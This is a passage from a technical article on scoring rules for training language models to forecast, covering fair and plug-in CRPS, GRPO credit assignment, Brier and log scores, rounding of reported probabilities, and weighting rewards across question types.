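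The excess is proportional to the spread of the model's own answers, so a model can lower it by spreading its answers less. Suppose the outcome follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model samples from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The expected distance from an answer to the outcome is √(2/π) √(1 + s²), and the expected distance between two answers is 2s/√π. The expected plug-in score is therefore

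[√2 √(1 + s²) − (1 − 1/K) s] / √π.

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

s² = c² / (2 − c²), where c = 1 − 1/K.

| Answers per question (K) | Best s under the plug-in score | Coverage of the model's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 47% |
| 4 | 0.63 | 70% |
| 8 | 0.79 | 80% |
| 12 | 0.85 | 84% |
| 32 | 0.94 | 88% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 89% |

With one answer, the plug-in score is the absolute error, so the best s is 0 and the model does best by always answering the median. Under the plug-in score, the best s approaches 1 as the number of answers K grows, but stays below 1 for any finite K. Under the fair score, c is 1, so the best s is 1 for every K.

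The incentive to narrow weakens quickly as the number of sampled answers, K, grows. With four answers, the best narrow model has an expected plug-in score of 0.676, compared with 0.705 for the honest one. With 12 answers, the scores are 0.608 and 0.611. In a short training run, a difference that small may matter less than the noise in the updates.

### What the fair score needs from the answers

With two answers, the fair score is

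½ (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y| − |x₁ − x₂|).

With two sampled answers, the fair score is zero if the outcome lies between them, however far apart they are. Otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer answer. If inflation turns out to be 4.1%, answers of 3.0% and 4.2% get a perfect score, and so do answers of 0% and 100%. With more than two answers, the fair score is the average of the two-answer score over all pairs.

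This doesn't reward extreme answers as long as the model draws them independently. A model whose distribution is too wide will often put both answers far from the outcome and on the same side of it. In the normal example, a model with s = 3 has an expected fair score of 0.83, which is worse than the honest model's 0.56.

The fair score fails, though, if the model can coordinate its answers. A model that writes two numbers in a single output could write minus a million and plus a million every time, and its fair score would be zero, the best possible for a pair, whenever the outcome fell between them. For a written list, the plug-in score is the correct one, because the list itself is the forecast. The best list of K numbers consists of the quantiles at levels 1/(2K), 3/(2K) and so on, which for two numbers are the 25 and 75 per cent quantiles.

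Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score*, shows that the fair score can also reward worse forecasts when the coordination between samples is much subtler. Weather centres run a model several times from slightly different starting conditions, then apply a correction to the resulting forecasts, called members, which act as samples. Roberts analyses a simple correction that uses the members' average to adjust each one. Starting from ten perfectly reliable members, the correction with the best fair score makes their spread 24 per cent too large for the typical error of their average. The score improves from 0.564 to 0.556 even though the forecast has become worse. With three members, the spread is 2.4 times too large and the score falls to 0.446.

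A neural network that let the members exchange information behaved in the same way on real temperature forecasts. It produced about 20 per cent too much spread when trained on nine members, and 2.8 times too much when trained on three. After the researchers removed average biases, the nine-member forecasts seemed to improve, but the same network applied to 100 members gave worse forecasts than no correction. A network that processed each member separately gave nearly the same results whether it was trained on three members or nine.

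A language model's rollouts are independent if each run sees only the question, but not if agents share notes, a prompt shows earlier answers and asks for a different one, or a program discards duplicates. Any of these would invalidate the fair score and might make the forecasts appear to improve.

The fair score has a second weakness, which Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) ran into in *AIFS-CRPS* when they trained a weather model at the European weather centre ECMWF. If every answer but one equals the outcome, the remaining answer can take any value without changing the score, because every pair then contains an answer with no error. This is more likely when a computer stores numbers at low precision, as is common in training. They therefore used a mixture of 95 per cent fair score and 5 per cent plug-in score, which they call almost fair. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic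 weather forecast models* (2026) uses the same definition. The mixture loses little accuracy. In the normal example, the best s is 0.98 with four answers and 0.95 with two, the numbers of answers that Lang and colleagues used in training.

In *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the two-answer fair score to train a weather model that generates tokens, as language models do. They replaced the random choice of tokens with a smooth approximation during the backward pass, so the gradient of the score could reach the model's parameters directly. This avoids having to divide a group's score among its members, but it works only if the whole calculation from tokens to forecast is differentiable. For goals where it isn't, such as predicting heatwaves that meet an official definition, they used GRPO.

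### Turning a group's score into a reward for each answer

GRPO needs a separate reward for each rollout. Arabi and colleagues prove that if every rollout in a group receives the group's score, subtracting the group's mean reward leaves every advantage at zero. When they trained a model to sample from a stated distribution, they tried to avoid this by splitting 256 rollouts into four groups and comparing the groups' scores. Median error did not improve for most of the training targets.

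An answer's credit can instead be derived from the CRPS itself. If the model becomes slightly more likely to answer x, the average distance to the outcome changes in proportion to |x − y|. The average distance between two answers changes in proportion to twice E|x − X′|, because x can be either member of the pair, and the 2 cancels the ½ in the formula. The credit for answer x_k is therefore

(average distance from x_k to the other answers) − |x_k − y|.

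Each sampled answer gets more credit the closer it is to the outcome and the farther it is from the other answers. With two or more answers, an update that uses this credit follows the gradient of the exact CRPS on average.

### Distribution-Aware Reward

*Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* introduces a different credit, Distribution-Aware Reward. Answer k's credit is the plug-in CRPS of the group without that answer, minus the plug-in CRPS of the whole group, so it is positive if the answer improves the group's forecast.

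In the paper's example, the outcome is 5 and the three answers are 3, 4 and 8. The plug-in score of all three is 2 − 20/18 = 0.889. Removing the 3 raises the score to 1.0, and removing either the 4 or the 8 raises it to 1.25. These increases are the credits, 0.11 for the 3 and 0.36 for each of the others. The 8 gets the same credit as the 4, although it is three times as far from the outcome, because it is the only answer above 5. The table shows the credits after GRPO subtracts the group's mean, alongside two other rewards.

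| Answer | Squared error | Distribution-Aware Reward | Same credit, from the fair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.67 | −0.17 | −0.33 |
| 4 | +3.67 | +0.08 | −0.33 |
| 8 | −4.33 | +0.08 | +0.67 |

Appendix C of the paper states that this leave-one-out credit adds no bias to the policy gradient, because the score of the group without answer k doesn't depend on answer k, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged. This is correct, but it only shows that the update follows the gradient of the plug-in score for K answers. The plug-in score is still biased, as the same appendix says, because its estimate of the distance between answers is on average (K − 1)/K times the true value. The appendix calls the resulting objective slightly conservative about spread. With the paper's 12 rollouts, the best s in the normal example is 0.85.

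GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which narrows the forecast a little more. The whole group's score is the same for every rollout, so it cancels and leaves only the scores of the smaller sets of K − 1 answers. On average, the update then follows the gradient of the plug-in score for 11 answers, and the best s falls to 0.84. The credit derived directly from the CRPS gives the same result here, because after the subtraction the two credits differ only by a constant factor. Subtracting the mean therefore brings back the bias that the fair estimate removes.

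Computing the leave-one-out scores with the fair formula corrects this. The terms that remain after centring are then fair scores of K − 1 answers, and the average of a fair score is the exact CRPS for any number of answers. The average update therefore follows the gradient of the exact CRPS for any K of 3 or more. The change multiplies the average distance to the other answers by (K − 1)/(K − 2), which is 1.1 with 12 rollouts. In the example with three answers the factor is 2, which is why the fair credit favours the 8 so strongly.

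The researchers also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and they see it as an advantage that the same reward formula then works for milliseconds and bytes. The division probably narrows the forecast further, as it does for written intervals, because it weakens the push to widen after an outcome far from the forecast more than the push to narrow after one close to it.

### What Distribution-Aware Reward achieved

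The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on five prediction tasks with real data. In two of them, the model predicted the running time of GPU kernels and the peak memory use of Python programs from their code. In the other three, it predicted properties of molecules given as text strings. The model answered without reasoning, training ran for up to 300 steps, and the final prediction was the average of 32 answers. For comparison, they trained the same base model either on the correct answers with ordinary supervised learning or with a squared-error reward for each answer.

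In the table, the spread is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by the standard deviation of the supervised model's answers. The CRPS figures use a separate scale for each task.

| Task | CRPS, supervised | CRPS, squared-error reward | CRPS, Distribution-Aware Reward | Spread, squared-error reward | Spread, Distribution-Aware Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel running time | 0.307 | 0.411 | 0.339 | 7% | 36% |
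| Program memory | 0.071 | 0.072 | 0.070 | below 1% | 15% |
| Solubility | 0.307 | 0.296 | 0.279 | 92% | 149% |
| Hydration energy | 0.460 | 0.478 | 0.420 | 56% | 98% |
| Lipophilicity | 0.505 | 0.561 | 0.498 | 26% | 58% |

The squared-error reward reduced the spread on every task, and nearly eliminated it on the two code tasks. Distribution-Aware Reward kept more of the spread and had the best CRPS on four of the five tasks. Its average predictions were also more accurate. The rank correlation between its predicted running times and the actual ones was 0.66, compared with 0.61 for supervised training and 0.60 for squared error. On hydration energy, its root-mean-square error was 2.36, compared with 2.76 for supervised training and 2.56 for squared error.

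Adding a bonus for variance to the squared-error reward gave most of the same improvement on hydration energy, with an error of 2.39. On the other four tasks it gave at most about a third of the improvement, and on two of those it gave none. A bonus for randomness did no better on any task. On most tasks, therefore, the benefit seems to come from placing the spread where the model is uncertain, not from variety alone.

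On average over the five tasks, the share of outcomes that fell inside the models' 90 per cent intervals differed from 90 per cent by 3 percentage points with Distribution-Aware Reward, 15 with supervised training and 42 with squared error. The researchers measured this after rescaling each model's spread with a standard recalibration procedure. Rescaling can correct intervals that are too narrow by a constant factor, which is the kind of error that the plug-in score causes. The result therefore shows that the model trained with Distribution-Aware Reward varies its answers more on harder questions, but not that their unadjusted spread is right.

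During training on the running-time task, the researchers recorded how often the 12 answers fell on both sides of the true value, which gives a rough check on the unadjusted spread. Distribution-Aware Reward raised this share from 37.7 to 53.6 per cent. If the answers and the outcome came from the same distribution, the outcome would be the lowest or highest of the 13 numbers 2/13 of the time, so it would fall within the range of the answers about 85 per cent of the time. Even a normal model with s = 0.84 would reach 78 per cent. The answers are therefore still too narrow or off-centre, and the plug-in bias explains only a small part of the gap between 53.6 and 85 per cent.

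Running time is also the only task where supervised training had the better CRPS. The researchers attribute this to a few difficult cases and report that leaving out the worst 2 per cent puts their method slightly ahead. But a wider distribution is meant to cover those cases, so excluding them removes much of the evidence that the model's answers were too narrow.

On this task, the rank correlation was 0.59 with four rollouts, 0.65 with eight and 0.66 with both 12 and 24. This agrees with the theory, under which a score computed from four rollouts favors far too little spread, but the noisier updates from smaller groups could also have lowered the correlation. The paper's five random seeds repeat only the evaluation, so the differences include an unknown amount of variation between training runs.

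The tasks also differ from forecasting. A molecule has one solubility, so the spread of the answers reflects what the model doesn't know, and a perfect model would have no spread. Future inflation would remain uncertain even for a perfect forecaster. The paper's one task with random outcomes is artificial and has a known distribution with two peaks, but the main results for it are point error and rank correlation, which don't measure how close the sampled answers came to that distribution.

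Explicit reasoning made the results worse. On solubility, the version that reasoned before answering gave less varied answers and had a root-mean-square error of 1.01, compared with 0.73 for the version that answered directly. The researchers say this may not hold for larger models or broader training, but most forecasting models reason first.

### Sampled answers from a list

The Brier score has a similar fair estimate. The score is 1 − 2p_y + Σ p_k², where p_k is the probability of answer k and y is the answer that occurred. The share of samples that match the outcome is an unbiased estimate of p_y. The sum Σ p_k² is the probability that two independent samples agree, so the share of sample pairs that agree is an unbiased estimate of it. *this-that-model-1.0* describes training on this estimate with 32 draws per question when the only evidence is a single observed outcome.

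If six rollouts on a question answer A, A, A, B, B, C and B occurs, two of the six match the outcome. Three of the 15 pairs agree on A and one on B. The fair Brier score is

1 − 2 × 2/6 + 4/15 = 0.60.

The plug-in version uses the shares 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 as probabilities and gives a score of 0.72. This score is too high on average by (1 − Σ p_k²)/K, which is the probability that two answers differ, divided by K. The CRPS has the same bias because both scores are differences of expected distances. For the Brier score, the distance is 0 between equal answers and 1 between different ones. Waghmare and Ziegel classify scores of this form as kernel scores.

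With a list of answers, the plug-in score moves probability from unlikely answers to likely ones. For n answers with true probabilities q_k, its best report is

p_k = q_k + (q_k − 1/n)/(K − 1),

provided that no p_k is negative. With four rollouts, true probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) give a best report of (0.56, 0.29, 0.16), and with two rollouts (0.67, 0.27, 0.07).

A rollout earns 1 if its answer is right and 0 if not, minus the share of the other rollouts in its group that gave the same answer. This share is an estimate of the exact probability used in *SanSi*'s reward, so the method doesn't need access to token probabilities. It also doesn't need a list of options, since a program only has to check whether two answers match. The method could therefore score the whole distribution of names that a model gives for the next prime minister, which rewards for a single written answer cannot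 do. For a group of eight rollouts, a judge would have to compare 28 pairs of answers.

Arabi and colleagues tested a version of this credit, which they call the witness advantage, in a setting where the true probabilities are known. Each rollout's credit is twice the difference between the target probability of its outcome and the share of the other rollouts that produced that outcome. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for about one GPU-hour, using groups of 64 rollouts. Excluding one family of targets with many rare outcomes, the model's excess total variation distance fell from 0.477 to 0.101 on the training distributions. On five families of distributions that the model had not trained on, it fell from 0.589 to 0.376.

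Supervised training fitted the same targets more closely than training with the witness advantage, but it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 10 points. Training with the witness advantage changed the score by 0.1 points. When the training data were opinion surveys and draws from an urn, training with the witness advantage lowered the score by 2.1 points.

They also proved that subtracting the group's mean introduces a bias towards concentrated answers, which moves the best distribution by at most 1/(K − 2) in total variation distance for a group of K rollouts. This limit is 0.016 with 64 rollouts, which hardly matters, but 0.17 with the eight rollouts that are common in forecasting work.

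The size of the credit matters as well as its sign. Arabi and colleagues tried a reward that depended only on whether each rollout's outcome was too common or too rare. It worked as well as the full credit on most targets but failed on distributions with many rare outcomes, where the median distance ended at 0.60, against 0.10 for the full credit. An outcome with a target probability of 0.001 almost never appears among the other 63 rollouts, so the sign-only reward keeps raising its probability until it reaches about 0.011.

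These experiments show that reinforcement learning can teach a model to sample from a distribution when the training program has the target probabilities. In forecasting, the program has only one outcome per question. It can replace the target probabilities with 1 for the answer that occurred and 0 for the others, which leaves the average update unchanged but makes each update much noisier.

### The log score has no such estimate

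No formula can give an unbiased estimate of the log score from a fixed number of samples. If the model gives the correct answer with probability p, the chance that exactly m of K samples are correct is a polynomial in p. The expected value of any estimate based on m is therefore also a polynomial in p, so it stays finite as p approaches zero, while the log score, −ln p, grows without limit.

The plug-in log score is infinite when the correct answer never appears in the samples, which often happens when the model gives that answer a low probability. If the model gives it a probability of 0.05, for example, it will be absent from 20 samples with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent.

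A common fix is to add one imaginary match and one imaginary miss to the counts, which keeps the estimate finite but removes most of the difference between small probabilities. With 20 samples, an answer with probability 0.05 gets an average score of 2.51 instead of the true 3.00, and one with probability 0.001 gets 3.08 instead of 6.91. This shrinks the gap between them from 3.9 to less than 0.6, so the score would barely reward a model for distinguishing the two probabilities.

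An unbiased estimate does exist if the number of samples can vary. The program samples until an answer first matches the outcome. If this takes N samples, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1), or 0 if the first sample matches. The term 1/k appears whenever the first k samples all miss, which has probability (1 − p)^k, so the average is

Σ (1 − p)^k / k = −ln p.

Sampling until the true answer appears takes 1/p samples on average, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. That is 20 samples for a probability of 0.05 and 1,000 for a probability of 0.001. The surprising outcomes that the log score is meant to penalise therefore need the most samples, and if the model gives the true answer no chance, the sampling never ends. For numbers, a finite set of answers has no density, so the log score first needs bins or a smoothing rule. Where the model's token probabilities are available,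 reading the probability of the outcome from them avoids the problem, except that a model that reasons first has a different probability after each chain of reasoning.

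## Rounded and coarse reports

The proofs in the earlier sections assume that a forecaster can report any number from 0 to 1. A language model could write 0.7183, but it nearly always writes a rounder number such as 0.7 or 0.75. A proper score then determines only which of these usual numbers is best to write. Rounded outcomes are a different problem. Yan and colleagues handled it by scoring the whole range that a published figure stands for.

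### Which probabilities models write

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, gave six language models 3,136 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. The models had to answer each question and state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100.

| Model | Most common value | Its share of answers | Share of the top three values | Different values used | Multiples of five |
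|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 21 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 92% | 17 | 97% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 78% | 28 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 82% | 24 | 90% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 89% | 19 | 92% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 90% | 15 | 95% |

Models favour multiples of five even on scales that contain few of them. When Dai and Wang asked for a confidence from 3 to 38, 58 to 68 per cent of the answers were multiples of five, although only 19 per cent of the whole numbers in that range are. Qwen3-30B gave a number clearly outside the range 21 per cent of the time. On the 0–100 scale, raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 lowered GPT-5.2's share of multiples of five only to 88 per cent. These results are for confidence in answers to questions with known answers, and forecasts of events may be less concentrated near 100.

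Untrained models seem to do better on coarser scales. For every model Dai and Wang tested, confidences on a 0–20 scale separated right answers from wrong ones better than those on a 0–100 scale. An appendix to *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that calibration generally got worse when models wrote a probability directly instead of choosing from bins. *Reliable Decision Making via Calibration Oriented Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) found that an older 8-billion-parameter Llama model did better on exam questions with a 0–10 scale, or with words such as "likely", than with a 0–100 scale.

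Dai and Wang's comparison of scales deserves some caution because its figures are hard to reconcile. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79 per cent of the questions where it wrote 100 and on 78 per cent of all questions. With those shares, the AUROC (the probability that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half) can't be above about 0.57, but the paper gives 0.79. Averaging over three sets of questions is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The counts of round numbers don't depend on the AUROC.

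### The best report on a grid

Suppose a model believes an event has probability q but can report only certain values. Under the yes/no Brier score, reporting p instead of q worsens the expected score by (p − q)², so the best report is the available value nearest to q. If the model can report only multiples of 0.05, it should report 0.70 for a belief of 0.72 and 0 for a belief of 0.02.

The log score has different switching points. A forecaster who must choose between a and a larger value b is indifferent when both have the same expected score, which happens at

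q = L / (L + ln(b/a)), where L = ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

For a = 0.01 and b = 0.05, L is 0.041 and ln 5 is 1.609, so q is 0.025.

| Available values | Halfway point (Brier) | Switching point (log score) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 1% | 0.55% | 0.39% |
| 1% and 5% | 3% | 2.5% |
| 5% and 10% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| 45% and 50% | 47.5% | 47.5% |

Below 50 per cent, the switch to the higher value comes at a slightly lower probability under the log score than under the Brier score, because the log score penalises putting too little probability on a rare event more heavily than putting too much. Above 50 per cent the switch comes at a slightly higher probability, which is 97.5 per cent for the choice between 95 and 99.

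Under the log score, a forecaster with any doubt should never report 0 or 1, because the expected penalty is infinite. If reports must be multiples of 5 per cent, the forecaster should therefore report 5 per cent for any belief below 7.2 per cent. But if the scoring program reads 0 as 0.001, as in the log-score training of Turtel and colleagues, the forecaster does best to report 0 for beliefs below 1.3 per cent and 5 per cent for beliefs between 1.3 and 7.2 per cent.

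### What rounding costs

With steps of 0.05, the rounding error is at most 0.025, so the Brier loss is at most 0.025² = 0.000625. If beliefs are spread evenly, the average loss is the step squared divided by 12, or about 0.0002. Log-score losses, measured in nats (natural-logarithm units), depend much more on where the belief lies.

| Belief | Written | Added Brier loss | Added log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
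| 47.5% | 50% | 0.000625 | 0.0013 |
| 2.5% | 5% | 0.000625 | 0.0080 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.0024 | 0.046 |

An honest forecast of 0.1 per cent has an expected log score of 0.0079, and reporting 1 per cent instead nearly doubles it. The same error barely changes the expected Brier score. Rounding therefore does little harm if a forecaster cares about the Brier score, but a lot if they care about rare events and write only multiples of five per cent.

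A better set of values would have smaller steps near 0 and 1. A small error δ in a probability q adds about δ²/(2q(1 − q)) to the expected log score, so the steps should be proportional to √(q(1 − q)). Nineteen values spaced this way start at 0.6, 2.4, 5.4, 9.5 and 14.6 per cent and are symmetric around 50. Rounding to these values adds at most about 0.006 to the expected log score, compared with 0.051 for the 19 multiples of five from 5 to 95. A prompt could come close to this by offering the usual round numbers plus 0.5, 2, 98 and 99.5 per cent.

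Rounding distorts long lists of answers more, because the errors add up. Suppose a model gives two leading candidates 50 and 30 per cent and ten outsiders 2 per cent each. Rounding to the nearest multiple of five reduces each outsider to 0, so the probabilities add up to only 80 per cent.

| What the model writes for the outsiders | What the program does | Added Brier loss | Added log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
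| 0 for all ten | divides by the total of 0.8 | 0.025 | infinite |
| 5% for all ten | divides by the total of 1.3 | 0.022 | 0.079 |
| 5% for any four, 0 for six | nothing, the total is 1 | 0.006 | infinite |
| 0 for all ten | shares the missing 0.2 equally among them | 0 | 0 |

The last repair is exact only because the outsiders are equally likely, but it will usually work better than dividing by the total, as it does when a model omits an answer. It too keeps the score proper. A prompt could also ask for a single probability for "any other candidate", which the model could easily write as 20 per cent.

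### What rounding costs human forecasters

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured how much accuracy real forecasts lose when they are rounded. They used 888,328 yes/no forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015, in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The participants also favoured round numbers, though less than the language models do. Multiples of ten made up 49 per cent of their forecasts, and other multiples of five made up another 25 per cent. About 19 per cent of all the forecasts were exactly 0 or 100 per cent.

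Friedman and colleagues divided the scale into equal bins, moved each forecast to the middle of its bin and recomputed the Brier score. Seven bins correspond to the seven-step vocabulary that American intelligence analysts use, from "remote" to "almost certain". Three correspond to low, medium and high confidence, and two to "likely" and "unlikely". The superforecasters are the 2 per cent of participants with the best record each year.

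| Forecasters | Average Brier score | Worse with 7 bins | With 3 bins | With 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15% |
| Trained, in groups | 0.136 | 3.3% | 17.8% | 49% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40% | 236% | 562% |

The superforecasters' percentages look so large partly because their scores on many questions were close to zero. Moving a correct forecast of 100 per cent to the middle of the top bin, at 93 per cent, adds only 0.005 to the Brier score, but that is a huge percentage increase when the score was near zero to begin with. The median increases for superforecasters were still large, at 10, 55 and 142 per cent. Most of the loss of accuracy from using seven bins came at the ends of the scale. Superforecasters' scores got 86 per cent worse on average for forecasts in the bottom and top bins, and 2 per cent worse in the middle one.

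For ordinary forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the median Brier score and improved the median log score by 7.5 per cent. Rounding helped because these forecasters were overconfident at the extremes, and it moved their forecasts away from 0 and 100. It would also help a model that is right 79 per cent of the time when it writes 100. Replacing its 100 with 93 would cut its excess Brier loss from 0.044 to 0.019.

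Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bins that did no detectable harm to each person's forecasts. The number averaged 11.3 for superforecasters, or bins about nine points wide. Multiples of five are finer than that, so rounding to them in the middle of the scale probably reduces even very good forecasters' accuracy only slightly. But 11.3 is a conservative estimate of the precision they need, because small losses go undetected in a limited number of forecasts and equal bins don't show the need for finer steps near 0 and 100.

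Writing more precise numbers isn't evidence of more precise knowledge. After controlling for skill, Friedman and colleagues found that people who more often avoided multiples of ten did not lose more accuracy from rounding. An hour of training in probability increased the precision people could use, but education and numeracy made no detectable difference.

### Quantiles and the rule that fills the gaps

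A model that reports quantiles can also round them, usually without worsening its score much. For the inflation forecast with a standard deviation of 0.4, rounding the median to the nearest 0.1 raises its expected quantile score by about 0.3 per cent, and rounding to the nearest 0.5 raises it by about 6 per cent.

The larger problem is that a few quantiles are a coarse report of a whole distribution. The quantile score needs only the stated values, but the CRPS and the log score need a full distribution, so the scoring program must have a rule for filling in the distribution between and beyond the quantiles. That rule becomes part of the forecast, and the report with the best expected score depends on it.

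Suppose a waiting time follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so its true 5 and 95 per cent quantiles are 0.05 and 3.00. If the program draws a normal curve through the two reported quantiles and uses the log score, the best normal curve has the same mean and standard deviation as the true distribution, both 1. To produce that curve, the model must report quantiles of −0.64 and 2.64, although a waiting time can't be negative. This report has an expected log score of 1.42, compared with 1.60 for the true quantiles, and lower scores are better.

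The score is still proper for the curve, in the sense that the model does best when the rule draws the curve closest to the model's own distribution. But the numbers the model writes are no longer quantiles, so reading them as quantiles is misleading. Asking for more quantiles reduces this distortion because the rule has less to fill in. Scoring the stated quantiles directly removes the distortion but ignores the shape between them.

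### ConfTuner

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, built the grid into the training loss. A model answers a question and then writes its confidence as a single token from a fixed list, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 100. The program reads the probability w_i that the model gives each token i and computes

loss = Σ w_i (y − i/N)²,

where N is the highest number on the scale and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if not. If the answer is right with probability η, token i has an expected loss of (i/N − η)² + η(1 − η). The whole loss is a weighted average of these, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the token nearest to η. That is the paper's theorem: a model with a 0.667 chance of being right should always write 67.

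Scoring sampled answers one at a time removes their spread for the same reason. Here the lost spread does little harm, because the number itself expresses the uncertainty. If m is the average confidence over the tokens, the loss equals (y − m)² plus the variance of the confidence. Any mixture of tokens that averages 0.667 minimizes the first part, but the second part makes the model choose one token. With 101 tokens, this adds at most 0.000025 to the Brier score.

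The loss covers every token on the list, so the model can learn from an unusual number without first sampling it. The loss does not reward staying in the right format, though, because it leaves out all other tokens. Without an extra term that kept the model close to its original output, the Llama version sometimes left out the confidence or repeated itself.

Li and colleagues trained three small models on HotpotQA questions and tested them on HotpotQA and four other question sets. The figures are averages over all five sets. A higher AUROC is better, and 0.5 is chance level.

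| Model | Scale in training | Calibration error, before | After | AUROC, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–100 | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0–9 | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0–9 | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

About 2,000 training questions were enough for the Llama model. The theorem describes only the lowest possible loss, and the trained models can be far from it. After training on HotpotQA, Qwen still had a calibration error of 0.42 on that set.

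Li and colleagues compared the two scales for the Llama model. The 0–100 scale gave a calibration error of 0.041 and an AUROC of 0.738, and the 0–9 scale gave 0.061 and 0.725. On the 0–9 scale a digit is read as a number of ninths, so a 5 means 56 per cent. Rounding to ninths adds 0.001 to the Brier score on average, which is too small to matter much, and the difference between the runs may be partly noise. Still, the result is a reason not to use a coarse scale for a model that will be trained on its confidences, even if an untrained model does better with one. The calibration measure sorts confidences into ten bins, so it can't show whether the trained model's answers at 64 and at 67 differ in accuracy.

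### Whether a reward can teach finer reports

Suppose a model's belief is 0.72 and it writes 0.70. If the event happens, the rounded forecast scores 0.0116 worse than the exact one, and if it doesn't, the rounded forecast scores 0.0284 better. On average the exact forecast is better by 0.0004, but the standard deviation of the difference is 0.018, which is 45 times as large.

A rough estimate of the number of questions needed to see such a gain follows from these two quantities. If rounding errors have an average square of δ², and v is the average of q(1 − q), the expected gain is δ² per question and its standard deviation is about 2δ√v. The total gain reaches two standard errors after

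n = 16v / δ²

questions. With multiples of five, δ² is 0.0002. If v is 1/6, close to the Brier scores of good yes/no forecasters, n is about 12,800. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain takes about 25,000 questions. For a model that already writes whole percentages, the gain from further precision is 25 times smaller and takes about 320,000.

Existing training sets are smaller than this. Turtel and colleagues trained on 7,076 questions to compare five scoring rules, and on 5,120 for *Future-as-Label*. In the five-rule comparison, the improvement from Brier training, measured on 965 test questions, had a 95 per cent interval of 0.012 to 0.031. The width of that interval is more than 90 times the average gain from dropping multiples of five. Extra rollouts on a question don't help, because they all share one outcome.

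Larger errors are much easier to learn from. A model that writes 95 and is right 85 per cent of the time, as GPT-5.2 was on Dai and Wang's questions, loses 0.01 per question, a loss that about 200 questions are enough to detect. Training can therefore correct overconfidence and move forecasts to other parts of the scale, as it did in the five-rule comparison, long before it can teach a model to write 72 rather than 70.

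Rare events are an exception. Suppose a model writes 1 per cent for events that really have a 0.1 per cent chance. With 500 such questions, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of the events happens, compared with 0.7 per cent if the true rate were 1 per cent. The evidence accumulates quickly, but only if the training set contains hundreds of questions about very unlikely events. The five-rule training set may not, since 27 per cent of its questions resolved yes.

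GRPO adds another obstacle because it can only reinforce numbers that appear in the rollouts. At temperature 1, GPT-5.2 gives a multiple of five 88 per cent of the time. At that rate, about a third of groups of eight rollouts would contain no other value. Even when another value appears, it may not be closer to the truth. Showing finer numbers in the prompt could help. The worked examples in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), for instance, have confidences such as 19, 44 and 67 per cent.

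Averaging several rollouts is a simpler way to get a finer forecast. If a model with a belief of 0.72 writes 0.70 in 60 per cent of rollouts and 0.75 in the rest, the average over many rollouts is 0.72. If each forecast is rewarded separately, the model would score better by writing 0.70 every time, but only by 0.0002 per question, which is probably too little for training to remove the variation.

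## Choosing and combining scores across kinds of question

Real forecasting work mixes kinds of question. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a tournament for forecasting bots in early 2026 in which 56 per cent of the questions were yes/no, 31 per cent asked for a number and 13 per cent were multiple choice. A model that trains on such a mix gets its rewards from several scores, which can differ greatly in size.

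The tournament included questions on how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and on the average American price of gasoline in April, which was 4.103 dollars a gallon. Suppose a model's forecasts have standard deviations of 20,000 vehicles and 0.15 dollars, and both outcomes fall one standard deviation from the mean. The CRPS is then about 12,000 for the vehicles and 0.09 for the gasoline. A 70 per cent forecast of an event that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.49. If the reward is the negative of each score, the Tesla question determines almost the whole update.

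The total is still proper, because each forecast affects only its own score. With unlimited training and capacity, a model would reach the honest forecast on every question whatever the scales. In practice training ends before that, and the scales determine which questions the model improves on. Optimisers such as Adam adjust the overall update size, so multiplying every reward by ten changes little, but they don't correct for one question outweighing another in the same batch.

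### Dividing by a constant

The CRPS stays strictly proper when divided by a positive number that depends on neither the outcome nor the forecast, but the choice of number matters a great deal. If the gasoline forecast has the right spread but its mean is off by half a standard deviation, the expected CRPS rises by 0.07 standard deviations. A yes/no forecast that is off by d raises the expected Brier score by d², so the two errors can be compared directly.

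| Scale for the gasoline question | Added penalty | Yes/no error with the same penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 0.010 | 10 percentage points |
| Cents | 1.05 | none is large enough |
| Divided by a range of 5 dollars | 0.002 | 5 points |
| Divided by the standard deviation | 0.070 | 26 points |

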